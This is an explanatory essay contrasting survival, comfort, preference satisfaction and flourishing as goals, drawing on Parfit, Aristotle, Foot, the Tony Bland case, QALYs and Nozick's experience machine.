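# What it means to optimise for human flourishing rather than comfort or survival

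## Survival, comfort, preference satisfaction and flourishing

Human flourishing means living well as a whole, which includes exercising one's capacities as well as how life feels. The idea goes back to the Greek notion of *eudaimonia*, usually translated into English as "happiness". Anyone who runs a hospital, governs a country or designs a machine to help people has to decide what their work should increase. They might try to help people flourish, or they might pursue a simpler goal by keeping people alive, keeping them comfortable or giving them what they prefer. These four goals lead to the same decision in most ordinary choices but conflict in some of the hardest, and the gap between them widens as the person or machine pursuing the goal becomes more powerful.

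### Four targets

Biological survival is the continued life of the organism, whatever that life is like, so even a person in a dreamless coma is surviving. Comfort is the absence of pain, strain, risk and frustration. A person's preferences are satisfied when the world is as they want it to be, whether or not they know it or feel satisfied. If a woman wants her son to be safe at sea and he is, her preference is satisfied even if she believes he has drowned. Flourishing includes friendship, understanding and work done well over a lifetime, and it can involve a good deal of suffering.

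A meal for a hungry child serves survival, comfort, preference satisfaction and flourishing, but these aims can also diverge, as they do in an invented case. Nadia is thirty, has just qualified as a doctor and has a heart condition that may shorten her life. She most wants to keep her late parents' shop exactly as they left it, and her second wish is to practise medicine. She can choose among four lives, and the table scores each from 0 to 10.

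| Life | Survival | Comfort | Preference satisfaction | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored ward: staff watch her heart day and night, the tests hurt, she never leaves, and she dies at 95 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Serviced flat: others do everything for her, a mild drug takes away worry, and she dies at 75 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| The shop: she keeps it as it was, with long hours, little company and no use for her training, and dies at 78 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
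| Hill clinic: she treats patients in a remote district, raises a daughter, makes close friends, and dies at 68 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Someone who aims at survival will choose the ward for her, someone who aims at comfort the flat, someone who aims at preference satisfaction the shop, and someone who aims at flourishing the hill clinic. If the columns are added up, the result depends largely on the weight given to each. With equal weights, the shop comes first, with 27 points to the clinic's 25, but if flourishing counts double, the clinic leads by 34 to 32.

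### Three theories of wellbeing

Which life is best for Nadia depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers use the word for what is good for someone in itself, as opposed to what is merely useful. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives wealth as an example of a merely useful good. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds. His division is now standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* offers a more expansive classification.

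According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, weighed an experience by how long it lasts and how intense it is. Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem and reading a tragedy, and found no single feeling common to all of them. He thought they were alike in that the person wants the experience while having it. He called the resulting theory Preference-Hedonism and illustrated it with Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. The theory implies that thinking in torment was the better state of mind for Freud because he preferred it.

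Hedonism is the closest of the three theories to the comfort target, but it only partly supports it. Comfort is the removal of bad experiences, while a hedonist also counts good ones and would send Nadia to the hill clinic if its joys outweighed its hardships.

Desire theory supports preference satisfaction because it holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they desire. Its present dominance owes much to economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists turned to preferences because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices reveal what people prefer. The theory needs some limit on which desires count. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, strongly wanting him to recover, and never hearing of him again. If every desire counts, the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's own life go better,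 which he found implausible. He therefore considered a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. This version still differs from hedonism, because it implies that a person who wants not to be deceived is worse off when deceived, even if nothing in their experience reveals the deception.

According to objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. He listed betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity as bad. A desire theorist may agree that deception harms its victim, but would say it is bad because the victim does not want it, whereas a list theorist thinks people do not want to be deceived because deception is bad. The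 flourishing target belongs with objective-list theory, especially the version called perfectionism, according to which things are good for us because they perfect human nature.

Parfit ended with a composite view rather than choosing between the three. On this view, it is good for someone to know things, act rationally, love and notice beauty, while strongly wanting to do so. He suggested that each side had mistaken a necessary part for the whole. If Nadia hates it at the hill clinic, then on this view she gains little from being there.

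None of the three theories makes bare survival the goal. A hedonist values staying alive because any further pleasure requires it, and a desire theorist values it for those who want it. A list theorist could add mere life to the list, but philosophers still argue over whether it belongs there.

### The function argument

The classic account of flourishing is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BCE. He begins by asking what people pursue only for its own sake. Wealth doesn't qualify, since people want it for what it buys. People choose honour and pleasure partly for their own sake, but also because they believe these will make them happy. Nobody chooses *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, for the sake of something else, and a life that has it lacks nothing. Aristotle admits that calling it the chief good is close to a platitude until someone says what it consists in.

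1. For anything that has a function, or characteristic work, its good lies in doing that work well. A flute-player's good, as a flute-player, lies in playing well.
2. Human beings have a function too. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet; it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
3. The human function must be peculiar to humans. Plants share the life of nutrition and growth, and horses and oxen share the life of perception. What remains is the active life of the part of us that has reason.
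4. A good performer of a function does the same thing as any other performer, but does it with the excellence proper to it.
5. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue (the Greek word also means excellence) and, if there are several virtues, with the best and most complete.
6. The activity must fill a complete life, since one fine day does not make a person happy, any more than one swallow makes a summer.

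The second step is the weakest, because Aristotle supports it with little more than analogies and a rhetorical question. The third step matters most here, because in it he excludes the life of nutrition and growth, which is biological survival, as something we share with plants. He had already dismissed the life of enjoyment two chapters earlier as fit for cattle.

Aristotle identifies happiness with activity rather than a feeling or a state of character, because a person could possess every virtue and still sleep through life or suffer the worst misfortunes, and nobody would call that person happy except to defend a thesis. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to those who compete, even if someone stronger is watching. He also thinks that someone who takes no pleasure in acting justly is not really just, so a good life is pleasant in itself, without pleasure added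 from outside. Because this pleasure comes with the activity, a drug that supplied the same pleasure without the activity would not provide the good life he describes.

Aristotle also thinks happiness depends partly on luck. Generous acts require money, political acts require allies, and he adds that lacking good birth, good children or even good looks spoils happiness. Small changes of fortune make no difference, but great misfortunes can crush a life, as happened to Priam, the king of Troy who prospered into old age and then lost his sons and his city. A good person in Priam's place would never become wretched, because he would never do anything hateful or mean, but he would not be blessed either. Aristotle's final definition of happiness therefore includes sufficient external goods throughout a complete life. Someone who wants to promote another person's flourishing can supply many of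 these goods, such as health, money, safety and schooling, but the activity counts only if that person performs it.

### From human nature to a person's good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wellbeing notes the objection that the function argument appears to conflate what is morally good with what is good for a person. Someone may agree that a good specimen of humanity is virtuous and still insist that their own good lies in pleasure, power or honour. Similarly, a good draught ox pulls heavy loads, but pulling them may do the ox no good. The objection reflects a wider doubt that what is good for people can be inferred from facts about what human beings are like.

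Philippa Foot (1920–2010), a British philosopher who helped to revive Aristotelian ethics, answered the wider doubt in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she took from her student Michael Thompson the idea that nobody can even recognise a living thing without some standard for its kind. To see an animal as eating, for example, we must assume it is taking in what normally nourishes animals of that sort. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (Lott, 2018) illustrates the logic with elephants. "The Asian elephant has four legs" describes how a kind of creature lives rather than giving a statistic, so it would remain true even if every living elephant had lost a leg to disease. Combined with "Annie the Asian elephant has three legs", it implies that Annie has a defect. A departure from the pattern that doesn't hinder the animal,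 such as a missing blue patch on a blue tit's head, is not a defect. On this view, describing a living thing already involves evaluating it, so no separate step from description to evaluation is needed.

Human beings, unlike elephants, act on a conception of what is good. Foot concluded that evaluating a human being must therefore include how well that person responds to reasons, and in Lewis's interview *Philippa Foot* she accepted the blunt summary that vice is a form of natural defect. She did not mean that virtue helps people survive and reproduce. She wrote that an inability to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing to remain childless need not be defective, because human good differs from plant or animal good.

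This still leaves the ox, who is good *as* an ox without this being good *for* him. Foot pointed out that the swiftest deer may be the first into the hunter's trap. Lott argues that such cases do not break the link between the two, because having a well-formed capacity is different from being free to exercise it. The trap is bad for the deer because it stops the running and feeding that make up a deer's life, which are what its swiftness fits it for. He says much the same about wolves in a zoo, who eat safely and never hunt. The food benefits them because it lets their organs work as a wolf's should, but they are worse off for not hunting. Nadia in her serviced flat is like the zoo wolf. On Lott's reasoning, hauling seems to be a use farmers make of the ox rather than part of the life of his kind, so the comparison with virtue fails.

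Foot herself chose the hardest case for her view, a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death for refusing to join the SS. She held that his choice was rational, and that her view did not require her to show that it served his interests or his strongest desires. This is a convincing account of acting well, but it is less helpful for understanding what was good for *him*, since the execution ended every other activity his life might have contained.

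Levy (2009) grants that natural goodness may be some sort of goodness but denies that it can be a foundation for practical rationality. In *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt reply to a common version of this worry. They argue that Foot never posited a duty to be a good human being from which other duties follow. Other critics doubt that the idea of stable life forms is compatible with a biology of genes and natural selection. Foot's defenders answer that biologists already rely on judgments about life forms when they pick out organisms to study.

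Foot has a good answer to the claim that nothing evaluative follows from the nature of a living thing, but she offers much less to anyone who wants a specification of human good. By her own account, its content comes from an understanding of human life that people have to work out and argue about, not from biology. Her book contains no neutral proof of the usual picture of a good life for someone who rejects it.

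### What a claim about flourishing means

Suppose two of Nadia's friends disagree about whether she flourishes in the shop. A realist about value holds that one of them is mistaken, because there is a fact about whether she flourishes that does not depend on what either friend feels. Foot was a realist of this kind. Her interpreters disagree about whether this fact is a natural one about human beings as living things or an irreducible fact about value.

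Anti-realists deny that there is any such independent fact. On the simplest anti-realist view, a speaker who calls a life good reports that they like it. McCarthy, in *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature*, says the guiding question of *Natural Goodness* is whether "she is good" means no more than that. If so, the two friends do not contradict each other, since each may be reporting correctly. Emotivists hold that the speaker expresses an attitude and reports nothing, so the friends clash as supporters of rival teams do. *Human Nature and Goodness* discusses both analyses along with a third, on which "good" names a simple quality that nobody can define.

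In her early work, Foot argued against the emotivists that attitudes cannot attach to just anything. If a man claims a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour, nobody can understand this as a moral judgment until he connects the clasping with some human good or harm. The example shows that talk of the good has limits, but an anti-realist can accept those limits and explain them by what people happen to care about.

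Realists and anti-realists can each accept any of the three theories of wellbeing. An emotivist, for example, can sincerely say that knowledge is good for people whether or not they want it, and in saying so express a firm attitude in favour of knowledge. When designers choose a target for a policy or a machine, a realist fears that they will get the facts about flourishing wrong, while an anti-realist will want to know whose attitudes they are building in.

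### What a target can leave out

Now suppose officials had posted Nadia to the hill clinic against her will. Her scores for survival and comfort could stay the same, but she would have lost some of her agency, the capacity to form her own aims and act on them effectively. A target that measures only outcomes gives no weight to who brought them about. One remedy is to count autonomy, or directing one's life by one's own values, as a good on the objective list, as some list theorists do.

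Dignity is a worth or status of persons that may not be traded against other goods. A target can include it in a weaker form, as one item on a list. Parfit, for example, counted its loss among the things that are bad for people. But enough of the other items on the list will outweigh it. Someone who believes in dignity as a status thinks it limits what anyone may do to Nadia, however much that would raise her scores.

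The subject of value is the being for whom things are good or bad, not the good states it is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wellbeing gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Nadia's friendships, however, are good for Nadia. Someone who counts only the amount of good in the world can overlook her, because the total stays the same if she loses her friendships and someone else gains an equal amount of friendship.

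### Proxies under optimisation

People who pursue these targets rarely measure them directly. They use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and a good proxy works well in ordinary cases. Optimising means searching the available options for the one that scores highest, and strong optimisation reaches options that nobody considered when choosing the proxy.

A simple calculation shows how maximising a proxy for wellbeing can cause harm. Suppose a doctor treats a patient in severe pain and judges success by pain relief. Each unit of a drug removes one unit of pain, which adds one unit of wellbeing, but a dose of *d* units also clouds the mind, which reduces wellbeing by *d*²/10 units. Pain relief is then *d*, and wellbeing changes by *d* − *d*²/10. Both rise up to a dose of five units, so sound evidence from doctors who prescribe small doses would suggest that pain relief is an excellent guide to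 benefit. The patient's gain peaks there, at 2.5 units, and falls to zero at a dose of ten. At fifteen, pain relief is higher still, but the patient is 7.5 units worse off than with no drug. A doctor who maximises pain relief would keep raising the dose anyway, because a maximiser will give up any amount of something its measure leaves out, in this case clear thought, for the slightest gain in what the measure includes.

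Parfit described a similar failure in a target that many people would accept, wellbeing measured as the sum of fulfilled desires, each weighted by its strength. In his example, someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you, every morning, with an extremely strong desire for another dose, of which you will always have a free supply. You would rather not be an addict, but that preference is weaker than the craving, which you satisfy every day. By this measure, the injection has made your life better. Parfit thought this plainly false and preferred theories that count only a person's desires about their life as a whole. For an optimiser, the easiest way to raise the sum may be to create desires that take little to satisfy.

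A life's length can inflate its total value, just as craving can. Parfit compared fifty superb years with an endless life barely worth living. If each superb year counts for 100 and each barely good year for 1, the endless life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit did not believe that it would be the better life, and he rejected the method of adding up value that implies it would be.

A welfare maximiser, an agent that chooses whatever produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, can reply that the doctor went wrong by maximising pain relief instead of the patient's wellbeing. The addict's case, on this view, refutes one theory of wellbeing but not the goal of maximising it. With the right theory and an accurate measure, the maximiser would stop at five units and leave the syringe in the drawer. This reply is correct as far as it goes, but it does not address the view that dignity limits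 what one may do for a larger sum. It also requires a measure that nobody has, and flourishing is harder to measure than pain. Aristotle told his readers to expect only as much precision as the subject allows, and offered them an outline of the good, but a maximiser needs a number for every option. Someone has to turn the outline into a scale, perhaps from years of schooling, number of friends or questionnaire answers, and that scale is also a proxy.

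## Keeping a body alive: Tony Bland

Biological survival is much easier to measure than flourishing, and hospitals can maintain it for years after a patient has lost all awareness. English judges first had to decide how far doctors must go to keep such a patient alive in the case of Tony Bland, a Liverpool supporter. He was seventeen when a crush at the Hillsborough football ground, on 15 April 1989, punctured his lungs and cut off the oxygen to his brain. His cortex, on which consciousness depends, never recovered, but his brain stem, which controls breathing and reflexes, survived. Doctors call this a persistent vegetative state. Bland breathed unaided and his eyes were open, but he was fed by a pump through a tube in his nose. He could not see, hear or feel anything, so surgeons operated on him without anaesthetic. Every doctor who examined him agreed that he would never be aware of anything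 again.

Within four months his consultant concluded that treatment was pointless, but a coroner warned him that he risked prosecution if he stopped it. The hospital trust therefore asked the courts to declare in advance that it could lawfully end all life-sustaining treatment, including the tube feeding, and let Bland die peacefully. His family agreed. His father told the court that his son "certainly wouldn't want to be left like he is", though Bland had never spoken about it. The Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own case, opposed the application and argued that stopping would be murder. Two lower courts sided with the hospital, and in February 1993 all five judges in the House of Lords did too, in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland*. Bland died the following month.

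### How the judges reasoned

The Official Solicitor argued that it is murder to take charge of a helpless person and then withhold food, intending that person to die. On this argument, pain might sometimes outweigh the presumption in favour of life, but Bland felt no pain, so nothing counted against the presumption.

Lord Goff, who gave the leading speech, replied that this started from the wrong question. The judges had to decide whether it was in Bland's interests for doctors to go on prolonging his life by these means, not whether it was in his interests to die. The change matters because English law requires a justification for giving treatment. A doctor who puts a tube into someone's body needs that person's consent or, if they cannot give it, must be acting in their best interests. Feeding Bland met this test as long as he might still recover. Once all hope had gone, it did him no good,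 and the duty to feed him lapsed. Stopping was an omission, and an omission that leads to death is a crime only if there was a duty to act.

The judges agreed that treatment did nothing for Bland, but they disagreed about whether he still had any interests. Lord Mustill thought he had "no best interests of any kind". Lord Justice Hoffmann, in the court below, thought it demeaning to say that an unconscious man has no interest in his privacy, his dignity or the manner of his death. He pointed out that people honour the wishes of the dead about their property because they think ignoring those wishes would wrong the dead, even though the dead will never find out. This is close to the disagreement between hedonism and desire theory. A hedonist has to side with Lord Mustill, but a desire theorist can side with Hoffmann, because a wish not to end up in such a state can go unfulfilled without the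 person knowing. Hoffmann's view implies that further survival probably went against Bland's interests, while Lord Mustill's implies only that it gave him nothing.

Several of the judges were uneasy about the result. Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that the whole purpose of stopping the feeding was to bring about Bland's death. He found it hard to give a moral reason why doctors could let Bland die over weeks but would commit murder by giving him a lethal injection, which would have spared his family the wait. Lord Mustill feared the decision would emphasise the distortions of a law that was already "morally and intellectually misshapen". Both wanted Parliament to take the matter over.

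### Being alive and having a life

Hoffmann said of Bland, "He is alive but has no life at all." The American philosopher James Rachels had already built a theory of euthanasia on this distinction in *The End of Life* (1986). He distinguished biological life, the functioning of an organism, from biographical life, which is what a biographer would write about, such as a person's plans, work, friendships and decisions. Bland's biological life continued for almost four years after his biographical life ended at Hillsborough.

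Rachels thought that being alive matters because it allows someone to have a life. According to Ruddick's *Biographical Lives*, Rachels hoped that doctors would replace the principle of the sanctity of life with one of the sanctity of *lives*, and so feel free to stop prolonging biological life once a patient had permanently lost consciousness. Ruddick suggests that friends can arguably extend someone's biography after death by commemorating them, but he doesn't see this as a reason to keep the body alive.

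One way to test the view is to imagine choosing between dying tonight and falling tonight into a dreamless coma that ends in death ten years later. If survival were good in itself, the coma would be worth a lot, perhaps even some sacrifice now. Most people would probably think the coma did them no good. Some would choose it anyway, for religious reasons or in case a cure was found, but on desire theory its value would depend on their wanting it.

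### The inviolability of life

The legal scholar John Keown (1998), in *The Legal Revolution*, argues that the Lords misunderstood the principle they were setting aside, the sanctity or inviolability of life. He places it between two views that he rejects. Vitalism holds that doctors must preserve life whatever the pain or expense, and the opposite view holds that some lives are of such low quality that it is right to end them. On Keown's account, life is a basic good, worthwhile in itself and a constituent of flourishing, like friendship and knowledge. It is not the highest good, and nobody has to sacrifice all the others to it, but intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong.

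Keown bases this on a dignity that every human being has and cannot lose. He distinguishes a radical capacity from an ability. A person may be unable to speak Swahili and still have the capacity to speak it. Infants and people with severe dementia, he argues, likewise share the capacity for reason that belongs to human nature, even if they cannot yet use it or no longer can. Their lives therefore deserve the same protection as anyone else's.

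The principle lets doctors withhold treatment that is futile or too burdensome, even if they foresee that the patient will die sooner. They must ask whether the treatment is worthwhile, never whether the patient's life is. Keown illustrates this with two babies. Angela has Down's syndrome and a blocked intestine that a simple operation would clear, so she should have the operation. Her parents would violate the principle if they refused it because they thought life with Down's syndrome was not worth living. Bertha will die within hours whatever anyone does, so her parents may refuse a ventilator.

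In *Euthanasia, Morality, and Law*, the legal philosopher John Finnis (1998) gives the account of intention that this position depends on. People intend their ends and the means they choose, but not everything they foresee. A traveller who flies across the Atlantic foresees jet lag without intending it. But a man who withholds insulin from a diabetic child to inherit a fortune intends the child's death, and he is a murderer even though he only omitted to act. By this standard, doctors who stop feeding a patient *so that* he will die are killing him. Most of the Lords said that the doctor's intention was to kill, so Keown objects that they left a law that forbids doctors to kill by action but permits them to kill by omission.

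Finnis also fears what will follow once doctors are allowed to aim at death. Using official Dutch figures for 1990, he counts more than 1,000 people who died after doctors gave them drugs to hasten death without an explicit request. When he adds every case in which a doctor withdrew treatment or gave pain relief at least partly to shorten life, the total reaches 26,350, over a fifth of all Dutch deaths that year. Cases in which shortening life was the doctor's main purpose made up about one death in twelve. The numbers are disturbing, but figures for a single year cannot show whether legal tolerance had increased the practice or only brought it to light.

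Keown's distinction between judging treatments and judging lives works well for the two babies, but it is much harder to apply to Bland. The feeding tube nourished him and caused him no pain. If being alive was a benefit to him, the treatment was clearly worthwhile. Anyone who calls it futile seems to have decided that his survival did him no good, which is the kind of judgment Keown wants doctors to avoid. Keown could reply that the tube was futile because it had no therapeutic benefit and could not improve Bland's condition. But food benefits healthy people without curing them of anything. The Official Solicitor's position was more consistent. He said that feeding a living patient is never futile, and he accepted that Bland's doctors would have to continue for as long as it worked.

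It is also unclear how bare life can be a good in the way that friendship and knowledge are, since those involve someone who understands or cares. Keown's defenders can answer that Bland was a living human being, rather than a mind that had left its body behind, so something good was still happening to *him*. The two sides disagree about whether anything can be good for someone who will never again have a point of view, and neither has an argument that should make the other concede. The appeal to human nature doesn't settle the matter because, like Lott's remarks about the three-legged elephant, it explains what Bland had lost but doesn't identify anything he gained from another year of life.

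In *The Law and Ethics of Medicine*, a review of a later book by Keown, Marquis states the inviolability thesis as two claims, that human life is an intrinsic good and that intentional killing is always wrong. Someone who doubts the first claim can still accept the second as a rule that protects patients from other people's mistakes about whose life is worth living.

### Lives seen from outside

Disabled people have good reason to want such a rule. Disability-rights advocates argue that outsiders consistently underrate lives unlike their own, because they imagine the shock of losing an ability and overlook the life people build afterwards. Disabled people often rate their own lives much more highly than others expect. Hoffmann acknowledged this when he spoke of people whose condition others think worse than death, but who find meaning and satisfaction in living. Lord Mustill rejected the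 idea that incapacity makes one life worth less than another, calling it the first step on a very dangerous road.

Hoffmann replied that Bland's case differed in kind, because a paralysed woman has a view of her own life that a doctor may fail to see, while Bland had none. This is convincing if the diagnosis is right, but doctors can be wrong about awareness too. In 2006, neuroscientists reported that a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state had responded to spoken instructions with the same brain activity as healthy volunteers. Bland's cortex had turned to fluid, so the finding casts little doubt on his case. But it supports the caution of Lords Browne-Wilkinson and Mustill, who declined to say what should happen to a patient with a glimmer of awareness.

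### Quality-adjusted life years

The hospital asked the judges to assume that its resources were unlimited. Health services cannot plan on that assumption, and many compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Economists give each state of health a weight, from 1 for full health down to 0 for a state no better than being dead, and multiply it by the years spent in that state. Some scales also allow negative weights. If treatment A gives patients ten more years at a weight of 0.5, it produces 10 × 0.5 = 5 QALYs. If treatment B gives them six more years at 0.9, it produces 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A hospital that aimed only at survival would choose A, and one that maximised QALYs would choose B.

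The QALY thus corrects the main fault of the survival target, since ten more years in Bland's condition would count for little or nothing. But the same weighting can count against disabled people. For example, two patients, Ann and Ben, might have the same cancer, and a drug costing £250,000 might give each of them ten more years. Ann would otherwise be in full health. Ben uses a wheelchair, and his state has a weight of 0.7 on the scale. The drug produces 10 QALYs for Ann, at £25,000 each, but only 7 for Ben, at about £35,700 each. If the health service pays no more than £30,000 per QALY, only Ann qualifies. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because Ben's first misfortune becomes a reason to deny him help with the second. The weights often come from surveys of the general public, so they can also include the errors that disability-rights advocates warn about.

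Defenders of the QALY reply that it measures the benefit of treatments, not the worth of people, and that a health service that ignores benefit will leave other patients sicker. They add that agencies usually assess a drug for a whole group of patients, so nobody would turn Ben away for using a wheelchair. That protects Ben, but not people whose disability comes from the illness the drug treats, because their extra years all count for less.

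Raising Ben's weight to 1 would create a different problem. At 0.7, an operation that let him walk for ten years would be worth 3 QALYs, but at 1 it would be worth none, and the service would have no reason to offer it. Some economists instead propose counting every added year as a full year, whoever lives it, and using quality weights only for treatments that improve health. This treats Ann and Ben equally, but it would also give a year in a permanent vegetative state the same value as any other. Avoiding that would require a threshold below which survival did not count, and disabled people would be concerned about who set it.

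### English law since Bland

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 now requires anyone who decides for an adult without mental capacity to act in that person's best interests. The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, explained what this means for life-sustaining treatment in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). A hospital had asked for permission to withhold certain treatments from a gravely ill man. Lady Hale held that decision-makers must consider a patient's "welfare in the widest sense", including its social and psychological sides, and must try to put themselves in the patient's place. Jones (2014) explains in *Case Comment* that a treatment is not futile if it brings the patient some benefit, even if it has no effect on the underlying disease. Recovery does not have to mean a return to full health, and it is enough if the patient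 regains a quality of life that he or she would think worthwhile.

This partly answers the disability objection, because the standard is the patient's own. It also departs from Lord Goff, who could not see how the personality of a patient in Bland's condition could be relevant. It gives less guidance about someone like Bland, who was seventeen and whose family had only an impression of what he would have wanted.

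The Lords had also advised doctors to apply to a court before withdrawing treatment in similar cases. In *An NHS Trust and Others v Y and Another* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Bland's case had not made this a legal requirement. Mr Y had suffered extensive brain damage after a cardiac arrest and never regained consciousness. Law & Religion UK reports in *Withdrawal of clinically assisted nutrition and hydration* that doctors no longer need a court's permission to stop tube feeding such a patient if they and the family agree that it is not in the patient's best interests. The law firm Bevan Brittan notes in *An NHS Trust and others (Respondents) v Y* (2018) that doctors must still follow the 2005 Act and the profession's guidance. They should go to court if the right course is unclear.

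## Pleasure without reality: the experience machine

Tony Bland's doctors could keep his body alive but could not give him any experiences. In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined someone with the opposite problem, whose experiences are as good as she likes but correspond to nothing outside her head. She floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain through electrodes, so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly to make each selection. Inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in for life.

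He expected them to refuse, and gave three reasons:

1. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Often we want the experience only because we want to do the thing.
2. We want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thought there was no answer to the question of whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave, kind or witty, and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide".
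3. We want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. Nozick thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality.

He then imagined improved machines. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced ourselves. Neither satisfied him, and he was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. An experience machine could give Nadia, the young doctor, every feeling she would have had at the hill clinic, but she would treat no patients and have no daughter.

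### Two arguments against hedonism

Many philosophers have treated Nozick's example as a refutation of hedonism, but they have not always had the same argument in mind. One argument depends on what people would choose. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. If only experiences make a life better or worse for the person living it, most people who consider the machine will want to plug in.
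2. Most people who consider it do not want to plug in.
3. Therefore, experiences are not the only things that make a life better or worse for the person living it.

Hawkins rejects the first premise because people want many things besides their own welfare. She would refuse the machine herself because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. A person can therefore refuse to plug in even if hedonism is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* suggests a more cautious argument, that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that reality is good for them. This argument is weaker if psychology offers another good explanation for the refusals.

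Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks that Nozick never meant to infer anything from people's choices. On his reading, the offer to plug in only helps readers see that doing so would not be best for a person, a claim that directly contradicts hedonism. Readers who worry that the machine will break down can imagine one that never does.

In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) recommends the other argument, which compares two lives that feel identical from the inside and involves no choice. Suppose Ruth writes novels and has a loving family, while Clara spends her life in a machine that gives her exactly Ruth's experiences.

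1. Ruth's life and Clara's contain the same pleasures and pains.
2. If hedonism is true, two such lives are equally good for the people living them.
3. Ruth's life is better for Ruth than Clara's is for Clara.
4. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Fear of tanks and reluctance to leave one's family do not affect this comparison. Lin thinks it gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not rule it out. Bramble finds it less persuasive than Nozick's original case, because calling the two lives equal seems more natural to him than saying that someone halfway through a real life would do best to plug in. Even if the comparison succeeds, it shows only that reality has some value. It cannot show how much pleasure reality is worth, because Ruth gives up none to have it.

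### What people choose

For decades, philosophers judged the experience machine by their own reactions and those of their students. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. Some were told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and others as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Dan Weijers (2014) asked students about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gave American adults a tidier version of Nozick's offer online, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already entered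 machines of their own. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, professional philosophers answered whether they would enter the machine.

| Study and sample | Choice | Favoured the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014), 79 students | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Weijers (2014), 82 students | What Boris should do | 55% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine or wake in prison | 87% |
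| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine or wake in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A short version of Nozick's offer | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | An experience pill | 53% |
| Weijers (2018), 140 adults | The tidier offer | 42% |
| Weijers (2018), 101 adults | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% |
| PhilPapers survey, philosophers | Whether they would enter | about 13% |

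De Brigard's results suggest status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If people refused Nozick's offer because they valued reality, most of those who learned they were already in a machine should have wanted to leave. But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the machine is the status quo in De Brigard's cases, so the bias favours staying in it. The samples are also small. With 24 students, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%.

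Weijers's experiment with Boris comes closer to measuring the bias, because Boris is equally used to both kinds of life. Weijers also tested intermediate versions, which let him break down the gap of about forty percentage points between responses to Nozick's offer and to Boris's choice. Removing distracting details accounted for sixteen points, choosing for a stranger for twelve, and balancing the status quo for the other twelve. Status quo bias therefore explains only some of the refusals. About 45% still chose reality for Boris, even though he had enjoyed himself much more in the machine and the question was only about what was best for him.

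Other distortions may explain some of the rest. A third of the students who refused Nozick's original offer gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as that the machine might fail. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) tested whether philosophers' training protects them from such distortions, and found them only slightly more consistent than other people. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion as another distortion, and points out that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

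Some people who say they want reality may mainly want to be with the people they love. When Weijers told respondents that their family and friends had already plugged into their own machines, the share who thought it best to plug in was 26 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Status quo bias alone can't easily explain the difference, since both groups were starting from ordinary life. Nearly a third of those told that their family and friends had gone still preferred to stay outside.

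The pill is weaker evidence against Nozick. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so those who take it still live among real people and events. People's answers about the pill therefore show whether they mind having feelings that don't fit their situation, but not whether they would give up contact with the real world.

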